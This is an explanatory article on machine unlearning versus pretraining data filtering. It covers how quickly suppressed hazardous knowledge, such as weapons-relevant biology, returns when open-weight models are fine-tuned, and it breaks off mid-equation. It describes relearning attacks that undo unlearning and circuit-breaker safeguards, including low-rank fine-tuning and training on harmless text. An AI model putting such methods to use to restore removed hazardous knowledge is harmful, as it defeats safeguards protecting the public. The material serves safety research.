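# Why never-learned knowledge resists fine-tuning better than suppressed knowledge

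## What is the difference between knowledge a model never learned and knowledge it was trained to suppress?

Almost everything a large language model can state about the world comes from the text it trained on. A model can fail to show a body of knowledge for two reasons. Its developers may have removed the relevant text before training, so the model never learned what it contained. Or the model may have learned the knowledge, and the developers then trained it further until it stopped showing that knowledge. They do this with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and sometimes with private or copyrighted material.

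A model that never learned a subject and a model trained to suppress it can look alike on an ordinary test. But if both are then trained on that subject, the suppressed model usually recovers the knowledge in far fewer steps than the other needs to learn it. This matters for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can train it however they like, and nobody can recall the copies. The reason for the difference is less clear, but the possible explanations are easier to tell apart after following a single fact through a model.

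### One fact inside a model

Take the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", which a well-trained model continues with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this example to explain how models recall facts. The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2, one of the two models in the study, has 48 layers; the other, GPT-J, has 28. Each layer adds something to each vector:

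$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, these models convert the last token's vector into a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in their vocabulary.

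Weights are the numbers inside the matrices that compute $a$ and $m$. GPT-J has six billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions, but the vectors change with every input. A representation is a pattern in these vectors that encodes something about the input.

Geva and colleagues found that models usually recall a fact in stages. Early layers, mainly through their MLPs, enrich the vector at the subject's last token ("Beats Music") with many attributes the model associates with the subject. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the prompt's last token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. When the researchers blocked the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The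 enriched vector is a representation of Beats Music, and the extraction is its readout, the later computation that turns a representation into an output.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple picture of how a model could store a fact. One neuron represents the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a single large weight connects them. For Beats Music, the weight would connect the company to "belongs to Apple". Real models probably spread facts over many weights, but the simple picture makes it easier to think about what it would mean for a fact to be absent.

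That weight grows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which starts from random weights and runs over a very large corpus. At each position in the text, a loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "Apple" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

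$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each document that mentions who owns Beats Music changes the link slightly.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a smaller, chosen set of data and starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a change from $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the pretrained weights. Much of the argument over suppressed knowledge concerns the size and direction of $\Delta\Phi$.

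### Two models, one wrong answer

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot say who owns Beats Music. One option is to create a filtered model by deleting every document that reveals the owner and pretraining on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology relevant to weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining and restored the harmless ones. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model with the same architecture and the whole corpus. With less training, a filtered model might be worse at biology simply because it is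 worse at everything.

The filtered model in the Beats Music example has learned English, the idea of one company owning another, and plenty about Apple. It lacks the link between Apple and Beats Music because nothing in its training led gradient descent to make the weight for that link large.

The other option is to start with an unfiltered model, which answers "Apple", and apply unlearning, a comparatively short run of training meant to remove chosen knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples on which it should perform as well as before. Afterwards the model no longer answers "Apple". The link may have shrunk to nothing, or it may be as strong as ever, with the vector for "Beats Music" still containing the owner's name and something later in the model stopping it from reaching the output. Both cases count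 as suppression, which means that training has lowered performance on a subject, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

The filtered model and the unlearned model both score about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four answers, the rate for guessing. Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with such questions. The most common test is WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its scores cannot distinguish the two models, but linear probes and relearning might. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to see what information is present there. Relearning means fine-tuning the model further and measuring how fast its performance returns.

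Any model will learn a fact if the training data repeats it often enough, so a relearning test needs a baseline. The baseline is an oracle model, trained from scratch without the forget set. (In practice, a filtered model approximates the oracle, but only as well as its filter works.) In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to define leftover influence, working with image classifiers small enough to retrain. They fine-tune the unlearned and retrained models in the same way, then measure accuracy on forget examples left out of the fine-tuning. If accuracy climbs higher in the unlearned model, it still held some influence of the forgotten data. In the running example, one would fine-tune both models on who owns various other companies and then ask about Beats Music. If the unlearned model answered "Apple", which the fine-tuning data never supplied,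 the answer would be hard to attribute to new learning.

The speed of relearning also depends on how well the fine-tuning is set up. A badly chosen learning rate can make a model seem more resistant to relearning than it is. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tune each model at several learning rates and keep the result that restores the most knowledge.

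### What unlearning methods minimise

Most unlearning methods are ordinary fine-tuning with a two-part loss. One part damages performance on the forget set, and the other preserves performance on the retain set. The methods differ in what the first part damages.

Gradient difference runs training backwards on the forget set. As Lee and colleagues write it, the model minimises

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

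with cross-entropy for both terms. The minus sign means that every step makes "Apple" less likely after "Beats Music is owned by", while the retain term keeps ordinary text predictable. It acts on outputs only. It also has no natural stopping point. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so pushing "Apple" from one in a million to one in a billion still counts as progress, and in practice the developer has to decide when to stop.

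Maximum entropy has a floor. It replaces the reversed loss with a penalty on the distance between the model's predictions and a uniform distribution:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability on forget examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000, "Apple" and every other token would each get 0.00002. Both objectives act only on outputs, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities satisfies them, whether or not it removes the link between Beats Music and its owner.

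Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, acts on internal activity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced both the method and the test, computes the loss at one chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activity there in the model under training, and $h_0(x)$ the activity in a frozen copy of the original. Then RMU minimises

$$L(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

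where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ a large constant and $\alpha$ the weight on the retain term. On forget text, the activity moves toward a point that has no meaning for the later layers. On retain text, it stays where it was. An earlier version of the method steered in a direction that was supposed to mean something: activity on the prompt "You are a novice at" some topic, minus activity on "You are an expert at" it.

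RMU changes only three layers, the one where it computes the loss and the two before it. For this reason, *The WMDP Benchmark* concedes that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The layers below and above those three work as they did before, but the layers above now receive noise when the model processes forget text.

Circuit breaking also acts on internal activity, and avoids the random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to stop models from completing harmful answers under attack, and others have since used it to suppress knowledge. It minimises

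$$L(\theta) = c_s \,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_{\text{forget}}), h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}))\big) + c_r \lVert h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activity points the same way as the old and 0 when the two are at right angles. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the rerouting term is zero once the activity has turned through a right angle. Zou and colleagues start training with all the weight on this term and gradually shift it until the two terms count equally at the end. They prefer this loss to RMU's because RMU's large constant needs careful tuning, and because a direction unrelated to the original one seems a more sensible goal than an arbitrary one.

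### Updates of low rank

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, circuit breaking also leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, called a low-rank update. People use the same kind of update to undo unlearning with little compute.

A weight matrix in a mid-sized language model might have 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. Full fine-tuning can change all of them independently. Hu and colleagues instead freeze the matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two thin ones:

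$$W = W_0 + BA$$

With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and $B$ has 4096 rows and 16 columns. The number of trainable entries is the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, or 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) spells out this count for matrices of this size. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the first step.

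For relearning, the update's low rank matters more than its small number of entries. $A$ reduces the input to 16 numbers, and $B$ builds a correction from them. Every correction is a mixture of the same 16 patterns, so the update can change the matrix in only 16 directions. That severely limits a model that has to learn a whole new field, but it need not be a problem when a single thing blocks knowledge the model already has. In the toy picture, switching the single weight from Beats Music to Apple back on is a rank-one change.

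If a developer suppressed knowledge by adding a low-rank update $BA$ to a model's weights, subtracting $BA$ restores the original model exactly. The subtraction has the same rank as the addition, so a low-rank repair exists for a circuit-broken model, though fine-tuning may not find it or anything nearly as good. A filtered model has no earlier state that contained the knowledge, so there is no guarantee that a low-rank repair exists.

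### Four explanations for the faster return

On one account, the difference lies in the readout, the step that turns a model's internal representation into a word. The unlearned model still represents Beats Music in detail, including its owner, and unlearning has only broken or masked the readout. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) most recently drew the underlying distinction, between suppressing a behaviour and losing the representation that supports it, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, used the term "wrapper" for the older idea that fine-tuning puts a thin layer over abilities that remain underneath. If this account is right, a linear probe should find the answer inside an unlearned model that no longer gives it, but not inside a model trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning should also restore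 many facts together, including facts absent from the new training data, because they share a readout. The account fits gradient difference and maximum entropy most naturally. RMU and circuit breaking are designed to scramble representations, so for them the account must add that the information survives in earlier layers, or in a form that a small correction can unscramble.

Another account considers only how far the weights move, not what they compute. Unlearning is brief, uses small learning rates, and includes a retain term that limits how much the model changes. The unlearned model therefore ends up close to the original, and a small change to the weights can take it back. Siddiqui and colleagues argue for a version of this account, which predicts that unlearning should last longer the farther the weights are from the original, whether the method targets outputs or internal activity.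 Methods that deliberately push the weights far away should therefore be more durable.

Closeness alone doesn't explain how the forgotten knowledge returns. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider two possibilities in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. The erasure might be so shallow that almost any disturbance undoes it, or the forgotten fact might share features with knowledge the model still uses, so that training on the remaining knowledge pulls those features back toward their old values. To distinguish the two, they propose measuring how much of the weight change during recovery is parallel to the line between the erased model and the original. The change would lie along that line if recovery reversed the erasure, and might then need very few directions to complete, whereas a random disturbance would mostly point elsewhere.

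The readout account and the distance account can both hold for the same model, but they make different predictions in some cases. For example, an unlearning method could change many weights that have nothing to do with Beats Music, moving the model far in weight space while leaving its representation of the fact unchanged. If distance protects against relearning, the fact should be slow to return, but if the representation is what matters, the movement gives no protection.

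Another view is that the unlearned model's quick recovery needs no special mechanism, since reactivating a circuit, meaning a set of weights that work together to produce a fact, is easier than building one. The filtered model has no circuit for the fact, so fine-tuning has to build it. O'Brien and colleagues began from a similar hypothesis, that if a model cannot learn unsafe knowledge in pretraining, an attacker will find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of it. If this view is right, fine-tuning a filtered model on unrelated text should bring back nothing, and fine-tuning on the subject should proceed at the same pace as new learning, or faster where the model has related knowledge to build on. Read strictly, the view also implies that suppression can at best resist fine-tuning as well as never having learned the fact.

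Finally, the difference may reflect the limits of current unlearning methods more than the nature of the knowledge. These methods usually train briefly, use little compute, and target a model's outputs or its activations at a few layers. A better procedure might close the gap. Lee and colleagues try distillation, training a new network with random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one, so that it picks up the behaviour without inheriting the old weights. If current methods are the problem, some procedure of this kind should turn a model that once had the knowledge into one that relearns it as slowly as an oracle model does, using less compute than filtering the corpus and retraining from scratch. Otherwise, the gap in relearning speed should persist even as the methods improve.

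## How much longer do filtered models resist fine-tuning?

Published estimates range from about one and a half times to more than ten times as long as suppressed models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on the biology they had kept out of pretraining, and the models still scored below an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, worked with medicine and smaller models, and their simplest filter held out only one and a half times as long as unlearning. The two teams used different filters and different criteria for when a model has caught up, and the choice of criterion strongly affects the result.

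### Taking biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's list of terms by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extract candidates from 15,231 papers on weapons-relevant biology. They kept 6,178 terms that such papers use disproportionately, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". On labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. The team accepted losing that harmless text in the stricter version of the filter because they worried more about missing relevant documents.

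In the last phase of pretraining, which covered 50 billion tokens and contained extra scientific text, the stricter filter removed 9.36% of documents and the milder one removed 4.96%. The milder filter kept flagged documents that its classifier approved, so the amount of science stayed about the same. Even the most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, and three other language models that saw only the answer options got between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two cleaner versions of the test. For the robust version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, which left 868. For the cloze version, they took the options out of the prompt and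 measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. The most probable answer counted as the model's choice. They dropped questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076.

Before any fine-tuning, the models scored as follows:

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust version | Cloze version |
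|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the cloze version but nine or ten points above chance on the robust version. The unfiltered model's scores are also modest, because the team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open model of similar size, gets 65% on the robust version and 46% on the cloze version. A filtered model has to gain only about 8 to 12 points to catch up with the unfiltered one.

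On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, the filtered models scored 43.2% and 44.8% and the unfiltered one 44.9%, so general weakness doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain them either. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on almost 99,000 such questions, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both gained about two points on the robust version, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

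For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with low-rank updates at six of its 32 layers. A second variant added latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to suppress the unwanted knowledge even when an optimiser perturbs its internal activity to bring that knowledge out. Before any fine-tuning, both variants scored lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice version and slightly higher on the cloze version. Fine-tuning reversed the multiple-choice ranking, in which circuit breaking had appeared to remove more knowledge, so a low initial score is a poor guide to how long the score will stay low.

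### Ten thousand steps on the missing subject

The team fine-tuned the models on the forget set that comes with WMDP-Bio, which is about the best material an attacker could get. It contains 24,453 papers, including papers that the test's writers drew their questions from. Each run went through the set twice in batches of 16 passages, for a total of 305 million tokens. For each model, two runs changed all the weights and two trained low-rank updates, and the published curves average the four. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

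The circuit-broken models' scores returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models' scores also rose, but were still clearly below the unfiltered model's at step 10,000. The claim that filtering lasts more than ten times as long is based on comparing those 10,000 steps with the several hundred within which earlier safeguards had failed. The figure is a lower bound because the experiment ended before the scores met. The result is surprisingly strong, given that the filtered models had by then been trained twice on the sources of many test questions.

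The learning rate, 0.00002 in every run, may have been too low for the filtered models. Rathi and Radford tried a range of rates on each of their models, and the fastest recoveries came at rates between 0.0003 and 0.001, at least fifteen times higher. Their models were smaller, and small models usually tolerate larger steps, so those rates don't apply directly to the larger models. But a rate high enough to undo a small correction may be too low to teach a model a whole subject. That would make the filtered models look more resistant than they are. O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably be more effective against their models.

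The difference was larger when the team repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings on harmless text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but both circuit-broken models quickly lost their protection, even though the new training data was not about dangerous biology. If WikiText contained enough biology to teach the answers, the filtered models' scores would have risen too, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge. A ratio of fine-tuning times makes little sense here, because more WikiText would probably never raise a filtered model's scores the way a little of it raised a circuit-broken model's.

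The missing-circuit explanation predicts this result for filtered models. The result for circuit-broken models is less decisive, because it is consistent with both a masked readout and a weight change too small to survive further training.

The advantage of filtering also seems to depend on the target being a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues took two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from another team and fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. One model had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text, but it was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. They argue that toxic or compliant answers require a certain style of response more than precise information, whereas precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove. Even for specialised knowledge, the protection is temporary. *The Effectiveness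 and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning protein models on the removed protein families restored nearly all the lost performance, though this took more resources for larger models.

### Medicine in smaller models

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content instead of dangerous content and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

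They compared three ways of filtering. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier judges to be medical. This is imprecise, because only about half the tokens on the deleted pages were medical, and many medical tokens remained on other pages, since just 23% of all pages contained none. The other two methods work on single tokens. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model receives them as input without learning to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

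They produced the unlearned model with RMU, using medical papers from the PubMed archive as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They ran RMU for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the loss on the forget set had levelled off. Then they fine-tuned every model on PubMed papers and measured how much training each needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text.

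At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the model with token removal needed 13 times as many. Token removal therefore lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering, so the choice of filter made a much bigger difference than the choice between document filtering and RMU.

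This makes "never learned" seem like a matter of degree. A model that has read the medical sentences on thousands of mostly non-medical pages has learned some medicine, so the 1.5 may reflect incomplete filtering as much as absent knowledge. The models' answers are consistent with this. Rathi and Radford asked chat versions of the largest models how adults usually get botulism. The document-filtered model mentioned food poisoning and undercooked meat, which are at least related, while the loss-masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

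In pretraining, document filtering raised the largest model's medical loss to the level that an unfiltered model reaches with about a thirtieth of the compute. Token removal raised it to the level reached with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Among the filtered models, then, the ones that had learned less medicine also relearned it more slowly. The RMU model did not fit this pattern, because it started with a medical loss about three times that of the token-removal model and still recovered first.

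The loss curves also have different shapes. The RMU model's loss plunges within the first couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models' losses fall gradually. Each step covers only about 41,000 tokens, so it seems much more likely that fine-tuning is removing an obstacle, which lets most of the RMU model's old predictions work again, than that it is teaching the model medicine.

For every method, restoring a larger model took a smaller share of its pretraining compute. The share fell faster for RMU than for any of the filters, so the advantage of filtering grew with size. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer fine-tuning tokens. In this set-up, a model with thirty times the parameters also trains on about thirty times as many tokens, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens makes up a share about thirty times smaller. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test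 with document filtering and counted the fine-tuning tokens. The number hardly changed between 113 million and 1 billion parameters.

The widening gap might partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues, whose model had 6.9 billion parameters, saw such a large advantage from deleting documents. But they also used a different subject, unlearning method and test, and the test alone could explain much of the difference.

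### When has a model caught up?

O'Brien and colleagues count correct answers, whereas Rathi and Radford measure how long a filtered model must be fine-tuned before its average loss on medical text equals the unfiltered model's. That average covers every token, and most tokens in a medical paper carry no medical facts. They belong to stock phrases, section headings, reports of statistical tests and ordinary grammar. A model that has read few such papers predicts these tokens badly too, but it can learn to predict them quickly.

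Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss after 0.10 million PubMed tokens, or about sixteen papers at the average length of those in WMDP-Bio's forget set. A model can learn how medical researchers write from sixteen papers, but it can't learn medicine from so few.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that one token in ten carries a medical fact and the other nine are ordinary. The losses per token might be:

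| Model | Ordinary tokens | Factual tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.20 |
| Filtered, before fine-tuning | 2.2 | 5.8 | 2.56 |
| Filtered, after fine-tuning | 1.8 | 5.8 | 2.20 |

The filtered model's average loss has caught up with the unfiltered model's without the filtered model learning a single fact. Where a fact comes up, the unfiltered model still assigns the right token about six times the probability that the filtered model does, since a loss difference of 1.8 corresponds to a factor of $e^{1.8} \approx 6$.

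One problem is that the unfiltered model in this comparison gets no fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi define their target as the loss of a model pretrained on the whole corpus, with no further training, and Rathi and Radford's description implies the same. If the unfiltered model in the example were also fine-tuned on the sixteen papers, and its loss on ordinary tokens also fell to 1.8, its average loss would be 2.02, still 0.18 lower than the filtered model's. A fixed target therefore makes filtering look weaker than it is, at least as a way of keeping out facts. The RMU model gets the same help with style, so the ratio of 1.5 may be a poor measure of how long either model would take to recover actual medical knowledge.

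O'Brien and colleagues seem to have compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model that was also being fine-tuned. They never say outright that they fine-tuned the unfiltered model, but their plots show a curve for it along the same fine-tuning axis, and they report in their summary that every model's score improved. A filtered model could then pass the unfiltered model's original score and still count as behind. This is a fair way to test whether the filtered model has lost its disadvantage, but the unfiltered model's original score is a more useful threshold for judging when an attacker has recovered what the filter removed.

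Accuracy is also a flawed measure. It changes only when the model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, so a model can learn a fair amount before its accuracy changes. In small models, accuracy can stay near chance throughout fine-tuning, which is why Glarou and Jaggi avoid it.

Accuracy can also rise without any new facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers to include false information, then mixed the results into the last phase of a filtered model's pretraining. They hoped that wrong beliefs would make the right ones harder to learn, but on most of their tests the scores were more likely to go up than down. False biology can't teach true answers, so the team suspects that the text made the model more familiar with biological concepts and therefore better at exploiting clues in the questions.

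Something similar may have happened when they attacked the filtered models by perturbing their internal activity without changing their weights. The attack worked surprisingly well on the robust multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. For filtered models, the cloze curves are probably the better evidence, because the cloze format doesn't let a model compare the options.

Glarou and Jaggi use a measure between the two, the loss on the correct answer to a medical question. It excludes the style of research papers, and it can improve before the correct answer becomes the model's first choice. Results on this measure sometimes differ from those on PubMed text. One of their billion-parameter models, trained to suppress medicine throughout pretraining, needed nine times as many tokens as a token-filtered model to reach the PubMed target. Yet by the end of a longer run, the two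 models' losses on the medical questions had converged.

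## Can fine-tuning bring back facts that it does not teach?

Fine-tuning can usually bring back facts that it does not teach, if the model once learned them and unlearning then suppressed them. Most of the relearning experiments described so far can't show this clearly, because their training data covered the same subject as their tests. A higher score might mean that an old fact had returned or that the model had just learned it. To distinguish these, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the removed facts, then test it on others that nobody could infer from them.

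### Training on some facts, testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised this test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed it, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

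$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning has only made the model less inclined to answer such questions, practice on T should undo that for V as well.

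The model must not be able to infer the facts in V from those in T, so Deeb and Roger used the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions grouped into loosely related subjects, and 785 WMDP questions left after they aggressively removed overlapping ones from a pool of 3,260. They also invented people with random birth years, and had to teach the model those years by fine-tuning. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

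On all three sets of pretrained facts, the unlearned models' accuracy on V returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The share of knowledge recovered could be lower than 88%, since guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. For example, if the original model scored 60%, the unlearned one would score about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. On the dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU stronger until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought the forgotten dates back.

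The experiment has no model that never learned these pretrained facts, so some of the recovered answers may be inferences. For example, one question is whether Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978, and a model could infer the answer if it retained the fact that Franco died in 1975. But inference seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because it would have to produce almost as many correct answers as memory on three very different sets of questions.

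For the invented birth years, the control is a set of Llama 3 models that had never seen them, which reached at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, and therefore so was accuracy. Sampling error alone could be as large as 5.5 points, so these two methods may well have removed the birth years. After RMU, most of the accuracy came back, so RMU had not removed them.

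Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. Random birth years also have nothing in common, so a model may store each one separately, which would let unlearning erase them individually. But the exact dates of unrelated events seem almost as isolated, and they returned. With only one set of fine-tuned facts, the cause is hard to determine. The result also depends on details of the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the "forgotten" years did come back. The result changed after a reviewer asked about the duplicates and Deeb and Roger removed them.

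They also ran the test on a model they had built to hide facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. The retain set was other invented people's birth years, so the model had to hide some people's years and not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%. So the test can detect hidden facts even when the hiding is selective.

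### Harmless text can be enough

An attacker may not have any of the removed facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried fine-tuning on text that was harmless or only loosely related to those facts. One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on the authors' biographies, then made it unlearn ten of them by gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term). They fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned one book by each author, then asked it to name each author's other books.

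Before unlearning, for example, the model knew that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Afterwards it gave the second title as "Tensor Law". Thirty steps of fine-tuning on text that mentioned only the first book brought back "Le Petit Sultan". After 48 steps the model had begun to overfit and answered "Promise by the River Algiers". Across all the authors, the success rate was above 70% after light unlearning and fell with further unlearning. A Phi-1.5 model that had never learned about the authors scored 0% after the same fine-tuning, so the titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

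The team's results on hazardous knowledge are less clear. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general articles about subjects such as influenza, filtered to exclude the answers to the test questions. GPT-4's average rating of one model's answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a 1-to-10 scale. Part of this gain may be restored fluency, because the unlearned model had often produced repeated word fragments, and the team did not test a control model without the hazardous knowledge. But at least for this model, arbitrary changes to the weights were not enough to raise multiple-choice accuracy. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at about 25%, while relevant text raised it to 48% in English and 44% in German.

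Other models can recover suppressed knowledge with less targeted fine-tuning. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on WikiText undid circuit breaking, and Siddiqui and colleagues restored forgotten examples in image classifiers by fine-tuning on retained data alone.

Hu and colleagues tested whether relearning one piece of text could bring back another. They had Llama 2 memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely, although the new data never included it. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought "Mark" back in every test. With three occurrences it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never returned. The unlearning had made both names unlikely but had left the link between them, so restoring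 "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

### Similar sentences matter more than a similar topic

Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten answers even when its text has little to do with the forgotten topic. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reported that barely relevant text brought back some answers, though more relevant text worked better. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the more relevant sets were also larger, so one pass through them involved more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as passages about Harry.

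They then tested the effects of topic and wording separately, using the TOFU benchmark and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model had to forget the full names of ten invented authors, which it had given in answer to questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same ten authors. The other used the same phrasing to ask for the full names of different authors. In one comparison, the first set recovered none of the names in 47 steps, although the names appeared in its questions and answers. The second recovered 80% after 23 steps. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered none with either set.

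A short calculation shows how training on one author can affect another. If a gradient step lowers the loss on a training example, it changes the loss on the forgotten example by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{forgotten}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{forgotten}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{training}}$$

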